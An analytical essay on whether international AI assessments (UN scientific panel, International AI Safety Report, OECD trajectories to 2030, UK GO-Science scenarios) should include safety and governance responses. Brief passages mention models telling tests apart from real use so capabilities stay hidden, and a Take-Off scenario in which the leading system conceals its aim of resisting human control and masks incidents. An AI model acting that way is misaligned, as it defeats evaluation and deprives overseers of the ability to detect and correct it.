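# Scenarios in international AI assessments: whether to include safety and governance responses

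## What an international AI assessment is, and what scenarios do in one

An international AI assessment is a formal review of existing knowledge about artificial intelligence, written by an expert body for governments. The experts read the published research, judge how strong the evidence is, and report where researchers agree and disagree. Most of this work concerns AI as it is now, but governments also want to know what is coming. If they ask what AI will look like in 2030, the body has to decide whether the futures it describes include any action by governments.

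The body can describe only a capability trajectory, which is how able AI systems might become over time, or it can also include responses. Responses are actions by governments or developers that change AI's development, use or risks, such as a testing law or better safeguards inside the models. The most contentious response is restraint, which means deliberately slowing, limiting or halting the development or deployment of advanced AI. The choice of whether to include responses is easy to overlook because a future in which nobody responds reads like a plain description of the technology, even though it also involves an assumption about politics.

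### Who writes the assessments

The newest producer of international AI assessments is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which passed without a vote according to the Assembly's library record. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, the Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They synthesise and analyse what others have published, and do no new research. They produce one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. Their first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific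 Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July, and the United Nations (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027.

Under the resolution, governments do not approve the panel's text, but the co-chairs hear their views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such bodies, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) had urged the UN to follow the IPCC and write its report together with member states, leaving the fast technical work to a separate group of scientists. The Assembly chose independent experts instead.

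That separate group already existed. The United Kingdom, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned what is now the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and leads a team of more than 30 writers, who together have full discretion over the content. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations give only technical feedback on drafts. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, roughly one a year, although the original mandate was for a single year. The latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different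 kinds of task), and makes no specific policy recommendations.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, relies on its own staff to study the subject. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four courses that AI progress might take. Nine national delegations and some outside experts commented on it. The paper is part of a numbered working-paper series with no annual cycle, and the OECD asks readers not to report it as the official view of the organisation or its members. The staff who wrote it therefore have more freedom than the UN panel, but less authority.

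The three producers overlap a good deal. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The OECD team took advice from him and from the Safety Report's writers, and the Safety Report then reproduced the OECD's scenarios in its chapter on 2030. When two of these bodies describe the future in the same terms, a government should probably count that as one analysis rather than two independent ones.

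### What the mandates allow

The UN panel's assessments must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". They may inform choices and describe options, but they may not recommend one. For example, an assessment could say, given the evidence, that "if governments required independent testing, fewer dangerous models would probably reach the public", but not that "governments should require independent testing". The usual reasons, given by Pouget and colleagues, are that prescribing actions puts a body's scientific credibility at risk and entangles it in global politics.

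In practice, the distinction between assessing and recommending is not always clear, whatever a panel's mandate. In the United Nations report of July 2026, the panel came close to making recommendations when it wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that AI systems able to act on their own are a change that "demands action".

The rule does not settle whether an assessment may describe responses. Including a licensing law in a scenario does not amount to recommending it, just as including stalled progress does not amount to recommending a stall. In the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University wants the panel's risk measurements to be comparable from year to year so that governments can tell whether their AI policies work, while the panel stays neutral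 on which policies they adopt. The panel seems to read its mandate similarly, since it plans a thematic brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness. Still, someone has to choose which responses to examine, and a lopsided selection could steer readers even if the text recommends nothing.

The other, firmer limit on the panel is that Resolution 79/325 confines its activities to "the non-military domain". This wording became stricter during the negotiations, which Costa Rica and Spain led. In the June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI, which left some room to argue about what the panel itself might study. The July draft limited the panel's activities as well, and the Assembly kept the change.

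The panel applies the limit strictly. It leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. Presumably it also could not describe a race between two armed forces or a treaty to restrain military AI, even though either could change the pace of civilian development. The resolution does not bind the OECD or the International AI Safety Report.

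### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

People use these words loosely, but they make different claims. Bengio and colleagues happen to include all three in their chapter on 2030.

A forecast is a statement about what will probably happen, ideally with a probability. For example, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute saw a 50% chance that AI models would correctly answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% of them by 2030. Forecasts can prove wrong. In its July 2026 report, the UN panel put the best score on the test's first three tiers at 88%. Those tiers are a somewhat different set of problems, but the experts' numbers look far too low.

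A projection extends a measured trend under stated conditions. It becomes a forecast only when someone claims that the trend will hold. One widely used trend is in the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Bengio and colleagues put it at about 30 minutes for software work at an 80% success rate, doubling roughly every seven months. If that pace held, AI systems could complete hours-long projects by 2027–2028 and days-long ones by the end of the decade. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over four years, doubling every seven months turns 30 minutes into about 58 hours. The UN panel cites a range of four to seven months for certain software tasks, and doubling every four months would give about 2,000 hours, or a full working year.

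A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, offered without a claim that it will happen. Hobbs and colleagues call theirs "plausible but uncertain futures" and assign them no probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, takes the same approach and uses its scenarios to explore uncertainty and stress-test policy. For example, a ministry can ask how a proposed law would fare if AI progress stalled and if it accelerated, and drop the law if it works in only one of those cases.

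Because a scenario carries no probability, nobody can mark it right or wrong afterwards as they can a forecast. Readers can check whether it is internally consistent and whether the set leaves out a future that matters. This is why people argue so much about which scenarios to include.

"Baseline" is also used in two senses. In this field it usually means the scenario against which others are compared, most often one without new policy. But on its publication page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the OECD offers its scenarios as "a baseline for analysing future developments", and GO-Science hopes that its own set will become a "shared baseline" across the British government. Both mean a common starting point for discussion, and neither phrase indicates whether the scenarios include new policy.

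### Types of scenario

Lena Börjeson and colleagues, in *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), sorted scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how a specific target can be reached. The first question calls for a forecast. The intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, in its 2016 methodological assessment of scenarios and models, matched scenario types to stages of policymaking. Its scheme is more useful here because it has a separate scenario type for policy.

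Exploratory scenarios describe what can happen by varying the forces that drive change and tracing where each combination leads. The OECD's four paths, from stalled to accelerating progress, are exploratory scenarios. In the OECD analysis, Hobbs and colleagues list regulation among the contextual factors that could alter the pace and direction of AI, along with economic conditions and public opinion. But regulation is one influence among many, and the scenarios don't show what any particular law would do.

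A response scenario specifies one or more responses and follows their effects. IPBES calls these policy-screening scenarios because they are used to try out a measure before anyone adopts it. To build one for AI, assessors could start from the OECD's path of continued rapid progress, add a rule that independent laboratories must test each leading model before release, and estimate how many dangerous capabilities the tests would still miss. They would miss some. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a capability could stay hidden until after release. Whoever writes a response scenario therefore has to estimate how well the response works, which is largely unnecessary in an exploratory scenario.

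Target-seeking scenarios start from a desired outcome and work back to the steps needed to reach it. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures did something close to this. According to the OECD (2024) summary of its fifth meeting, the group described desirable and undesirable futures, then explored which trajectories might lead to the good ones and which actions might steer away from the bad ones. Choosing a target is a value judgement, which is awkward for a non-prescriptive body. A UN panel could hardly invent its own target, but it could use one that governments have already agreed on, such as the Sustainable Development Goals, which resolution 79/325 invokes.

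### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The standard terms for judging assessments in research on them come from *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), by David Cash and colleagues. Credibility is the scientific adequacy of the evidence and arguments. Salience is relevance to what decision-makers need to know. Legitimacy is the perception that the process treated opposing views and interests fairly and respected people's differing values. Cash and colleagues argued that an assessment needs all three to have much influence, and that efforts to strengthen one tend to weaken the others.

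Pouget and colleagues found the same conflicts in AI. Peer review supports credibility, but the most current information about leading systems is proprietary and unreviewed, so an assessment that requires peer review loses salience. Wider participation helps legitimacy but slows the assessment. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise, which would mean giving up credibility to gain legitimacy. Tone can also cause disagreement. Ireland's representative on the Safety Report's advisory panel dissented from the interim version because its general tone seemed "excessively negative".

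Whether to include responses affects all of these. A minister drafting a bill will find an assessment more salient if it covers what the bill might do, but the assessment will be less credible if its estimates of those effects are guesswork. A government may doubt that the process was fair if the assessment leaves out its preferred policy or includes one it detests. How much each of these matters for policy uptake, the use of an assessment's content in government decisions, is partly an empirical question.

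There are three main positions on whether to include policy responses. The first is that an assessment should describe capability trajectories and their risks but leave responses out, because choosing and judging them is up to governments. The second is that it should set response scenarios beside a baseline without new policy, so readers can see what difference a given action might make. The third is that those response scenarios must include deliberate restraint, because leaving out slowing or stopping AI development implies that governments don't have those options.

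## How current assessments describe the future of AI

The assessments of AI's future published in 2026 all mention policy, but they treat it differently. In the OECD's scenarios, policy is one of several possible reasons why AI progress speeds up or slows down. The International AI Safety Report covers risk management in a separate chapter from the one on 2030. The UN panel mostly treats policy as a condition for good outcomes. The UK government's scenarios, a national set with a global scope, include what other governments do but are meant to leave out what the UK government does.

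### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs and colleagues think AI progress could stall, slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate by 2030. They score each possibility on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (checking one's own reasoning), memory and learning, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each scale.

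If progress stalls, those scores still hold in 2030. If it slows, language rises to 4 and a few of the weaker abilities rise to 3. AI systems are then useful assistants, but they need clear instructions and a human to check important decisions. If progress continues, six of the nine scales reach 4, and AI systems carry out long digital projects within limits set by people. If it accelerates, seven scales reach 5 and the two physical ones stay at 4.

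Each trajectory has two variants. For example, a stall could still produce better narrow tools or simple agents, and continued progress could produce systems that are very capable but forgetful, or that are useless outside a computer. The variants of the fastest path are artificial general intelligence, which scores 5 on every scale, and superintelligence, which scores above the human level on the seven cognitive scales. The eight variants differ in what the systems can do but not in how governments or developers respond, so none includes, for example, a licensing regime that covers the leading models.

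Policy comes into the analysis in two places. Hobbs and colleagues list regulation as a contextual factor, alongside influences such as the spread of AI through the economy and geopolitical fragmentation. Governments also decide who gets energy and water, which data centres need in large amounts. In Chile, for instance, a data centre project stopped for a time over concerns about its water use. Hobbs and colleagues consider both the direction and the size of these influences uncertain, and they don't try to estimate them.

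Policy also appears within the trajectories themselves. Each has a passage on how the world might get there, mostly about technology and investment, with a sentence on other causes near the end. Progress might slow, for example, because investment falls, the public is cautious, or "policy deliberately or unintentionally slows development". The sentences for the other three trajectories are almost the same, but with policy stalling, supporting or speeding up development.

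So a deliberate slowdown and a technical one belong to the same scenario. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe capabilities, since sorting futures by cause as well as outcome would soon produce too many. The cause also matters little to some readers. A labour ministry, for example, can use the scores to see which jobs AI could do in 2030 without knowing what led to them.

For other purposes, the cause of slow progress matters a great deal. If AI systems in 2030 match the scores for slow progress, it could be because developers ran out of good training data, or because the leading countries agreed in 2027 to cap the size of training runs. In the second case, the chips and know-how for more powerful systems may already exist, so a government has to worry about cheating and about what happens when the cap ends. It may also have gained time for safety research. The OECD's account of slow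 progress does not describe either case in enough detail to compare them.

Hobbs and colleagues also give an unbalanced account of whether each trajectory is plausible. Their arguments for and against all four cover the returns to larger models, the limits of reasoning training, the cost of computing power, new algorithms and the productivity of programmers. They don't weigh how likely it is that governments would slow AI, or whether they could. The historical comparisons have a similar slant. Hobbs and colleagues compare a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. They attribute this to a physical cause, the sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound.

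The OECD team's way of gathering evidence probably explains this. It interviewed nine experts, chosen for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, and asked them eight questions about capability levels, the evidence for them, how much human help the systems would need and when AI might overtake people. None of the questions was about regulation or safety measures. The experts' answers mostly fitted slow or continued progress, though all nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The answers are useful evidence about the technology, but readers can't learn much from them about what a treaty or a testing law would do.

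### The OECD's numbers and the measurements of 2026

Hobbs and colleagues made the trajectories concrete by extrapolating time horizons for seven kinds of task. They took the starting points and growth rates from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. For software, the starting point was a time horizon of 137 minutes at a 50% success rate, and the growth rate was a doubling every seven months. An annex to the paper gives a simple rule for each scenario.

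| Scenario | Rule | Software horizon in mid-2030, at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than 1 month |

The second rule has a large effect over a few years. If the first doubling takes seven months, the next three take about 9, 12 and 15 months. Four doublings then take about 43 months instead of 28.

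The accelerating scenario assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds ten times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes seven months, the horizon would become infinite within 70 months. That is not a realistic forecast, and the OECD's figures stop at a horizon of one month because Hobbs and colleagues think the measure breaks down for longer tasks. They also call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". With 30%, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3% it could take until 2034. The extrapolations were only one input, alongside the research literature and the interviews.

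A "day" in these figures is 24 hours of work, not a working day. The annex equates a month with 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is every hour of an average calendar month. The figures for science questions confirm this, because they start at 741 minutes and one doubling, to 1,482 minutes, appears as one day. The two days in the slow scenario are therefore at least 48 hours of skilled work, or six eight-hour working days. The 24 days in the next scenario are 576 hours, which would take a full-time employee more than three months. The text of that scenario describes tasks that take a person roughly a month, which doesn't quite match the 24-day figure.

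According to GO-Science, Claude Opus 4.6, from the American developer Anthropic, had reached 12 hours on METR's software horizon by February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. That is about three times what the OECD's stalled scenario allows for 2030. The scenario starts from 137 minutes, although the same annex puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 217. Its plateau is only about a quarter above what GPT-5 had already reached.

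AI systems are also close to the two-day time horizon that the OECD's slow scenario gives for 2030. Two more doublings would take them from 12 hours to 48. At the United Nations panel's rate of one doubling every four to seven months, that would happen between October 2026 and April 2027, more than three years early. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Reading the OECD's two days as working days would suggest that this model had already reached the slow scenario's level, but a 16-hour horizon still has to triple to reach 48 hours.

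I would not put much weight on the exact multiples.

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. The horizons assume a 50% success rate, and Hobbs and colleagues estimate that they would be five to ten times shorter at 80%. GO-Science adds that the measure covers software tasks and does not imply the same autonomy in other work. A system with a very long software horizon could still score 2 for handling physical objects on the OECD's broader scales.

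AI progress could still stall, but the measurements show that it would do so at a higher level than the OECD paper assumed. Hobbs and colleagues mention a future in which rapid progress lasts until 2027 and then stops. An assessor who wanted to add a response to these scenarios, such as a pause beginning in 2027, would have to start from newer figures, because the OECD paper used information only up to October 2025.

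### The International AI Safety Report

In his foreword, Bengio presents the OECD's scenarios and the experts' forecasts as one of the main changes from the previous edition. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues describe the four trajectories in one sentence: progress could slow or plateau (for instance, because of bottlenecks in data or energy), continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically (for instance, if AI systems begin to speed up AI research).

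Both examples are technical or physical. The summary omits the OECD's brief point that policy might deliberately slow development. The examples are not meant to be a full list, but many officials will read only the summary and could easily conclude that the pace of AI depends only on data, electricity and algorithms.

The report discusses safety and governance responses at length in a separate chapter. Its three main chapters cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks. The first chapter includes the section on capabilities by 2030. The third covers developers' practices, technical safeguards, monitoring, models that anyone can download, and ways to make society more resilient. This order is sensible for a review of evidence, but it separates the possible futures from the measures that might change them or limit their harm.

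The report's central problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", shows that the two subjects depend on each other. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. How long a government can safely wait depends on AI's trajectory. Two more years of study might add little risk if progress plateaus but a great deal if it accelerates.

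The report also contains material that assessors could use to build a link. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. In another foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw draws attention to "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. Such a commitment is already a small response scenario, and assessors could ask when each trajectory would trigger it and whether the safeguards would be ready. Models might never reach some of the thresholds if progress stalled, but if it accelerated, a company might cross several within months and need all the safeguards at once. Most of these initiatives are voluntary, so the assessors would also have to consider what happens if a company breaks its promise.

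### The UN panel's conditional futures

The United Nations panel describes the future mainly in conditional statements in the executive summary of its July report. The panel writes that if the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling at the recent rate, agents will soon do work that takes programmers days or weeks. It adds that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and the methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

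The first of these is a projection of capability. The second already involves a response, because the size of the gap depends on how fast both AI and risk management improve. The panel describes a future in which safety work stays behind, but does not describe one in which it catches up or say what that would take.

The panel comes closer to comparing futures with and without a policy response when it discusses the economy. It expects that with investment in skills, infrastructure and labour-market institutions, AI can create new kinds of jobs, and notes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. Without such investment, it warns, AI could widen inequality, displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital. This sets a response scenario beside a baseline in two sentences, but omits the details a finance ministry would need to use it, such as how much investment is required,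 who would make it, when it would start and how many jobs would depend on it. The panel's caution is understandable, since it finds that existing governance instruments rarely include measures of how well they work in practice.

The United Nations panel notes that leading developers have already begun to restrict the deployment of models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds, and gives this as a reason governments need independent assessments now. This response counts as restraint in the sense used here, though it is limited and voluntary. It affects which systems people can use, so it matters even for a forecast of adoption meant to avoid politics, and an assessor who considered only what the best models can do would miss it.

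The panel intends to extend its analysis to "the trajectories, tensions and opportunities" that will shape AI, but it has not committed to a particular kind of trajectory. The OECD's four trajectories are an obvious starting point for the 2027 report because many of the same people are involved in both efforts. If the panel adopts them unchanged, it will also adopt their treatment of policy.

### The British scenarios

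GO-Science published its scenarios in June 2026 as an update to a set from 2023. For the 2023 set, more than 70 experts helped identify five critical uncertainties, which are important factors that are hard to predict. Combining two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty gave 32 possible scenarios. The team removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

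GO-Science scores each scenario in the new set from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. "Security" includes whether AI systems act as intended and stay under human control, and "global cooperation" includes whether countries agree on standards. GO-Science therefore builds into its scenarios two things that the OECD treats as background.

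The result is five scenarios. In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best ones, spreading both benefits and misuse. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress is faster, and AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People mostly keep their jobs in Augmented Growth, but in Transformation Economy large numbers lose them and profits flow abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, an arms race leads to the neglect of safety, and the leading system hides its aim of resisting human control.

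The slowest of these paths is faster than the OECD's slowest. A score of 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than today's, so progress doesn't stall in any of the British scenarios. The difference may reflect the four months of progress between the two publications, or a different judgement about what departments need to prepare for.

#### Which governments act

The scenarios leave out any policy intervention by the UK government so that departments can use them to test their own policies. If a scenario already included a British law on AI testing, a department could not use it to find out what such a law would add.

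Governments are very active in some scenarios. In Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on safety standards after dangerous incidents, and international rules require humans to stay involved in most military uses of AI. In Take-Off, the leading American companies merge into a partnership with the US government, which controls access to the best systems, and China nationalises its AI sector. In Open Frontier, export controls and a conflict in East Asia restrict the supply of computing power, which slows progress. When governments slow AI in these scenarios, they do so as a side effect of rivalry and war rather than to make AI safer.

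British policy is also hard to leave out of the scenarios. In Augmented Growth, the allies that set shared standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, so those standards would seem to require a British decision. The same scenario includes transformed public services, which the British government presumably had to buy and organise. Most of the GO-Science document excludes only UK intervention, but a passage on public trust puts "government interventions" in general out of scope.

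An assumption in an annex matters more than the points above. Among the things that "would also need to be true" in all five scenarios, GO-Science lists that regulation, large-scale redistribution such as a universal basic income, or a public backlash has not prevented the course of events described. This political assumption covers governments everywhere. It allows for laws that shape how people use AI but excludes any response strong enough to change that course. GO-Science deserves credit for stating it, since many capability trajectories probably depend on the same unstated assumption.

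#### What a comparison of the scenarios can tell

Some of the scenarios share a capability path, so comparing them can seem to test what governance achieves. For example, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, but Augmented Growth scores 5 for global cooperation and 2 for labour displacement, while Transformation Economy scores 1 for cooperation and 4 for displacement. A reader could conclude too quickly from these scores that international cooperation saves jobs.

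The scenarios can't support that conclusion, because too much else differs. Transformation Economy also has wider adoption, and two American companies dominate its market. GO-Science attributes the better outcome for workers partly to legal and social barriers to automation and a shortage of computing power. The security scores are 5 and 4, a small difference for such a large gap in cooperation. The writers also chose all these scores to make the stories coherent and contrasting, rather than calculating them. To isolate the effect of a safety standard, they would have to write the same scenario with and without it.

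GO-Science leaves policy responses to government departments. It suggests that they test a proposed policy in each scenario, or choose a preferred future and work backwards from it (the target-seeking approach). It also encourages them to imagine shocks. In one example, governments and leading developers agree on checks for AI systems, but the checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its uses. In another, the whole world unexpectedly supports common safety standards. Both would make good response scenarios for an international assessment, but GO-Science includes them only as prompts in a table.

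The UK Department of Health and Social Care has already added responses to scenarios that lacked them. It took highly capable AI as given and asked how the UK would deploy and govern it in health, so it kept only the three faster scenarios. It then extended them further into the future and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, researchers and people from the AI sector. The case shows that users can add responses themselves, but that doing so takes a lot of work, even for a large ministry with the scenario team nearby. Many UN member states could not do the same, and the United Nations panel reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

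GO-Science makes one general claim about policy, that government intervention matters. Its main findings include that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm "without government intervention", and elsewhere it states that more positive futures are possible with the right intervention. Its scenarios don't include those futures, so readers don't learn which intervention is needed or how much difference it would make.

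The table sets out how the four documents compare.

| Document | How it describes the future | Likelihoods | Where policy enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, February 2026 (Hobbs and colleagues) | Four capability trajectories to 2030, with eight variants | None | As a background factor, and as one possible cause of each trajectory |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 (Bengio and colleagues) | The OECD's trajectories, with expert forecasts | For some forecasts, none for the trajectories | In a separate chapter on managing risks |
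| UN panel, July 2026 (United Nations) | Conditional statements in the executive summary | None in the summary | As a condition for benefits and for avoiding harm |
| UK government, June 2026 (GO-Science) | Five scenarios for 2030, built from six uncertainties | None | Through other governments' actions; British policy is left for departments to add |

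## The case for leaving policy responses out

The best-documented reason for leaving responses out is that GO-Science wants government departments to add the policy to its scenarios themselves. Three other arguments are reconstructed from remarks by assessment authors and members of the OECD's expert group on AI futures: describing a response can look like recommending it, nobody can project politics the way they project technology, and governments that disagree about regulation might still accept one account of what AI can do.

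### Experts describe the conditions, governments supply the policy

The first argument is based on policy stress-testing, also called wind tunnelling. The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* defines this as testing policy options against a set of scenarios to see how well they stand up to a range of external conditions. A condition is external if the policymaker doesn't control it. Experts supply these conditions, and a ministry brings the draft policy. Users of the office's template for the exercise, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), rate each option in each scenario as "robust", "modify" or "will not work".

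New Zealand's DPMC, the department that supports the prime minister, tells its officials that wind tunnelling, or testing policies against scenarios, requires an existing set of scenarios. It also warns that people can be subject to confirmation bias when they test their own policies. The Government Office for Science's *Policy stress-testing* worksheet tells facilitators to keep groups within the logic of their scenario and not let them change it to make a policy work better. Scenario writers who include the policy and decide how well it works break that rule before the workshop starts.

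Other foresight practitioners work in the same order. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, for policymakers to test policies against. According to the OECD summary of its expert group's November 2024 meeting, members discussed scenarios of what AI might become able to do, then scenarios of its effects on particular sectors, which could guide how governments regulate those sectors. At the June 2024 meeting, according to the OECD summary, one member suggested that the group study "mediocre futures", in which a few capabilities advance dramatically and other things remain the same. The effects of a change are easier to see when everything else stays the same, which is also a reason to hold policy constant.

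### Testing an incident-reporting law

Suppose a ministry drafts a law requiring AI developers and large users to report serious incidents within three days, then tests the draft against the four OECD trajectories. The descriptions of AI systems below come from Hobbs and colleagues, while the law and the verdicts are hypothetical.

| Trajectory | AI systems in 2030 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
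| Progress stalls | Need detailed prompts and human review | Robust | Someone is usually there to notice a failure |
| Progress slows | Do tasks of hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions | Modify | Failures can occur between reviews, so the law should also require activity logs |
| Progress continues | Do month-long projects, with regular automated retraining | Modify | The system may have changed before an inspector sees it, so developers should have to keep old versions |
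| Progress accelerates | Pursue broad goals over any length of time and learn continually | Will not work alone | People may not recognise a failure, or may recognise it too late |

The ministry could make the last test harder by borrowing from GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, in which the leading system hides its aims so well that incidents appear isolated or spurious and fixes appear to work. Every report might then arrive on time without anyone seeing the pattern. The ministry would learn that it also needs investigators who can examine the systems themselves.

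Now suppose the trajectories already assumed a law like this one. Say there would be 100 serious incidents a year without it and 70 with it. The ministry starts from 70 incidents, adds its law, still gets 70 and concludes that the law is useless. If it compares the 70 with today's figure instead, it may credit the law with changes that have other causes. The figure of 70 also rests on the assumption that the law would work, which is what the ministry wanted to find out.

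This is a good argument against putting a response into every scenario, but it doesn't rule out writing the same trajectory twice, once with the law and once without, so that the ministry can compare 100 with 70. The practical difficulty is that covering several policies this way takes too many scenarios. Five policies that governments either adopt or don't adopt give 32 combinations, and applying those to four trajectories gives 128 scenarios, so assessors would have to pick a few.

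The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges the argument more directly. The group, which wrote the AI 2027 forecast, thinks many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they improve the world. On this view, writing a response into a scenario tests the response. Someone writing a scenario about incident reporting would have to decide who notices the failure, who reads the report and what they do next, and might find that nobody fills one of those roles. That seems a useful way to find gaps, although advocates who test their own proposal are prone to the bias that DPMC warns about.

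The division of labour is also harder to apply internationally. GO-Science writes mainly for the British government, so it can leave out British policy and keep everyone else's, but the UN panel writes for all governments. A ministry in Nairobi doesn't control American or Chinese AI laws, while Washington and Beijing each set their own. If the panel leaves out the policies of every government it writes for, the Nairobi ministry has to plan for a world in which neither the US nor China passes any new AI law.

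The trajectory is also not always independent of the policy being considered. GO-Science tells users to ask whether their proposal makes certain scenarios more likely. Most countries' incident-reporting laws probably would not, but an American limit on the size of training runs could move the whole world from one trajectory to another. Judging how serious this problem is requires evidence about how much policy can change the pace of AI.

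### Describing a response can look like recommending it

At the November 2024 meeting, the OECD's experts discussed the need for "a clear separation" between reports on the science of advanced AI and reports on policy responses based on that science. This was about whole reports, and the OECD summary doesn't link the idea to any mandate, so it supports this argument only indirectly. In a discussion of risk thresholds, the levels at which someone has to act, some of the experts similarly distinguished the size of a risk, which researchers can study, from how much risk to tolerate, which is a value judgement.

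The argument is that a body not allowed to recommend policies can safely report the size of a risk, but to write a response scenario it has to choose one response out of dozens, decide how strictly governments enforce it and judge how well it works. If that scenario turns out better than the others, many readers will take it as advice, even with a disclaimer. Governments that dislike the policy will conclude that the body has exceeded its mandate and may be less willing to believe its findings about the technology.

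The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises its readers to present scenarios as possible futures rather than as a plan, and not to give a positive name to the one they prefer. Its own AI scenarios show how hard this advice is to follow. One of them, Augmented Growth, combines shared safety standards with an economic boom and many new jobs. GO-Science added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, but an official who opposes international standards could easily read it as promoting them.

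The rule allows assessors to describe a policy option, so a response scenario does not in itself break it. Assessors can also show responses failing. If they described one incident-reporting law that floods the ministry with trivial reports and another that exposes a dangerous fault early, readers would find it harder to see the pair as advocacy.

Leaving responses out can also steer readers, since someone who sees only futures without new policy may infer that policy can't do much. This part of the reply needs evidence about how real readers behave, to show which misreading is more common and which does more damage to trust.

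### Technology has measured trends and politics does not

The data on AI development are unusually good. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and that from 2012 to 2023 the amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. That halving is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, so the two trends together are equivalent to at least an elevenfold annual increase in computing power at constant efficiency. An assessor can project these trends and check them again the next year.

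Policy responses don't follow a measured trend, such as a doubling time, that an assessor could extrapolate. A single election can reverse a country's AI policy, and even a law that survives may do little if the regulator has no staff. An assessor who adds a response to a trajectory therefore combines a measured quantity with two guesses, about whether governments will act and how well the action will work. Readers may not be able to tell which part of the result came from the measurement. This argument is a reconstruction, since Hobbs and colleagues don't give the uncertain influence of regulation as a reason for leaving responses out.

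Uncertainty alone doesn't justify leaving policy responses out of assessments if they include capability trajectories, which are also hard to project. Hobbs and colleagues found the evidence insufficient to rule out any of their four trajectories, and the experts they consulted had low confidence in their own predictions. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that AI research lacks widely accepted methods for long-term forecasting and that estimates of when AI will reach particular levels can differ by decades or even centuries.

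The measured trends also depend on choices, so some parts of the trajectories that look technical depend on decisions that no one has made yet. Training runs can keep growing only as long as investors pay for them and governments let developers have the electricity. The OECD's experts pointed out that the amount of human help AI systems need is partly a design choice and could vary substantially between futures. A regulator could influence that choice by requiring human approval for certain actions.

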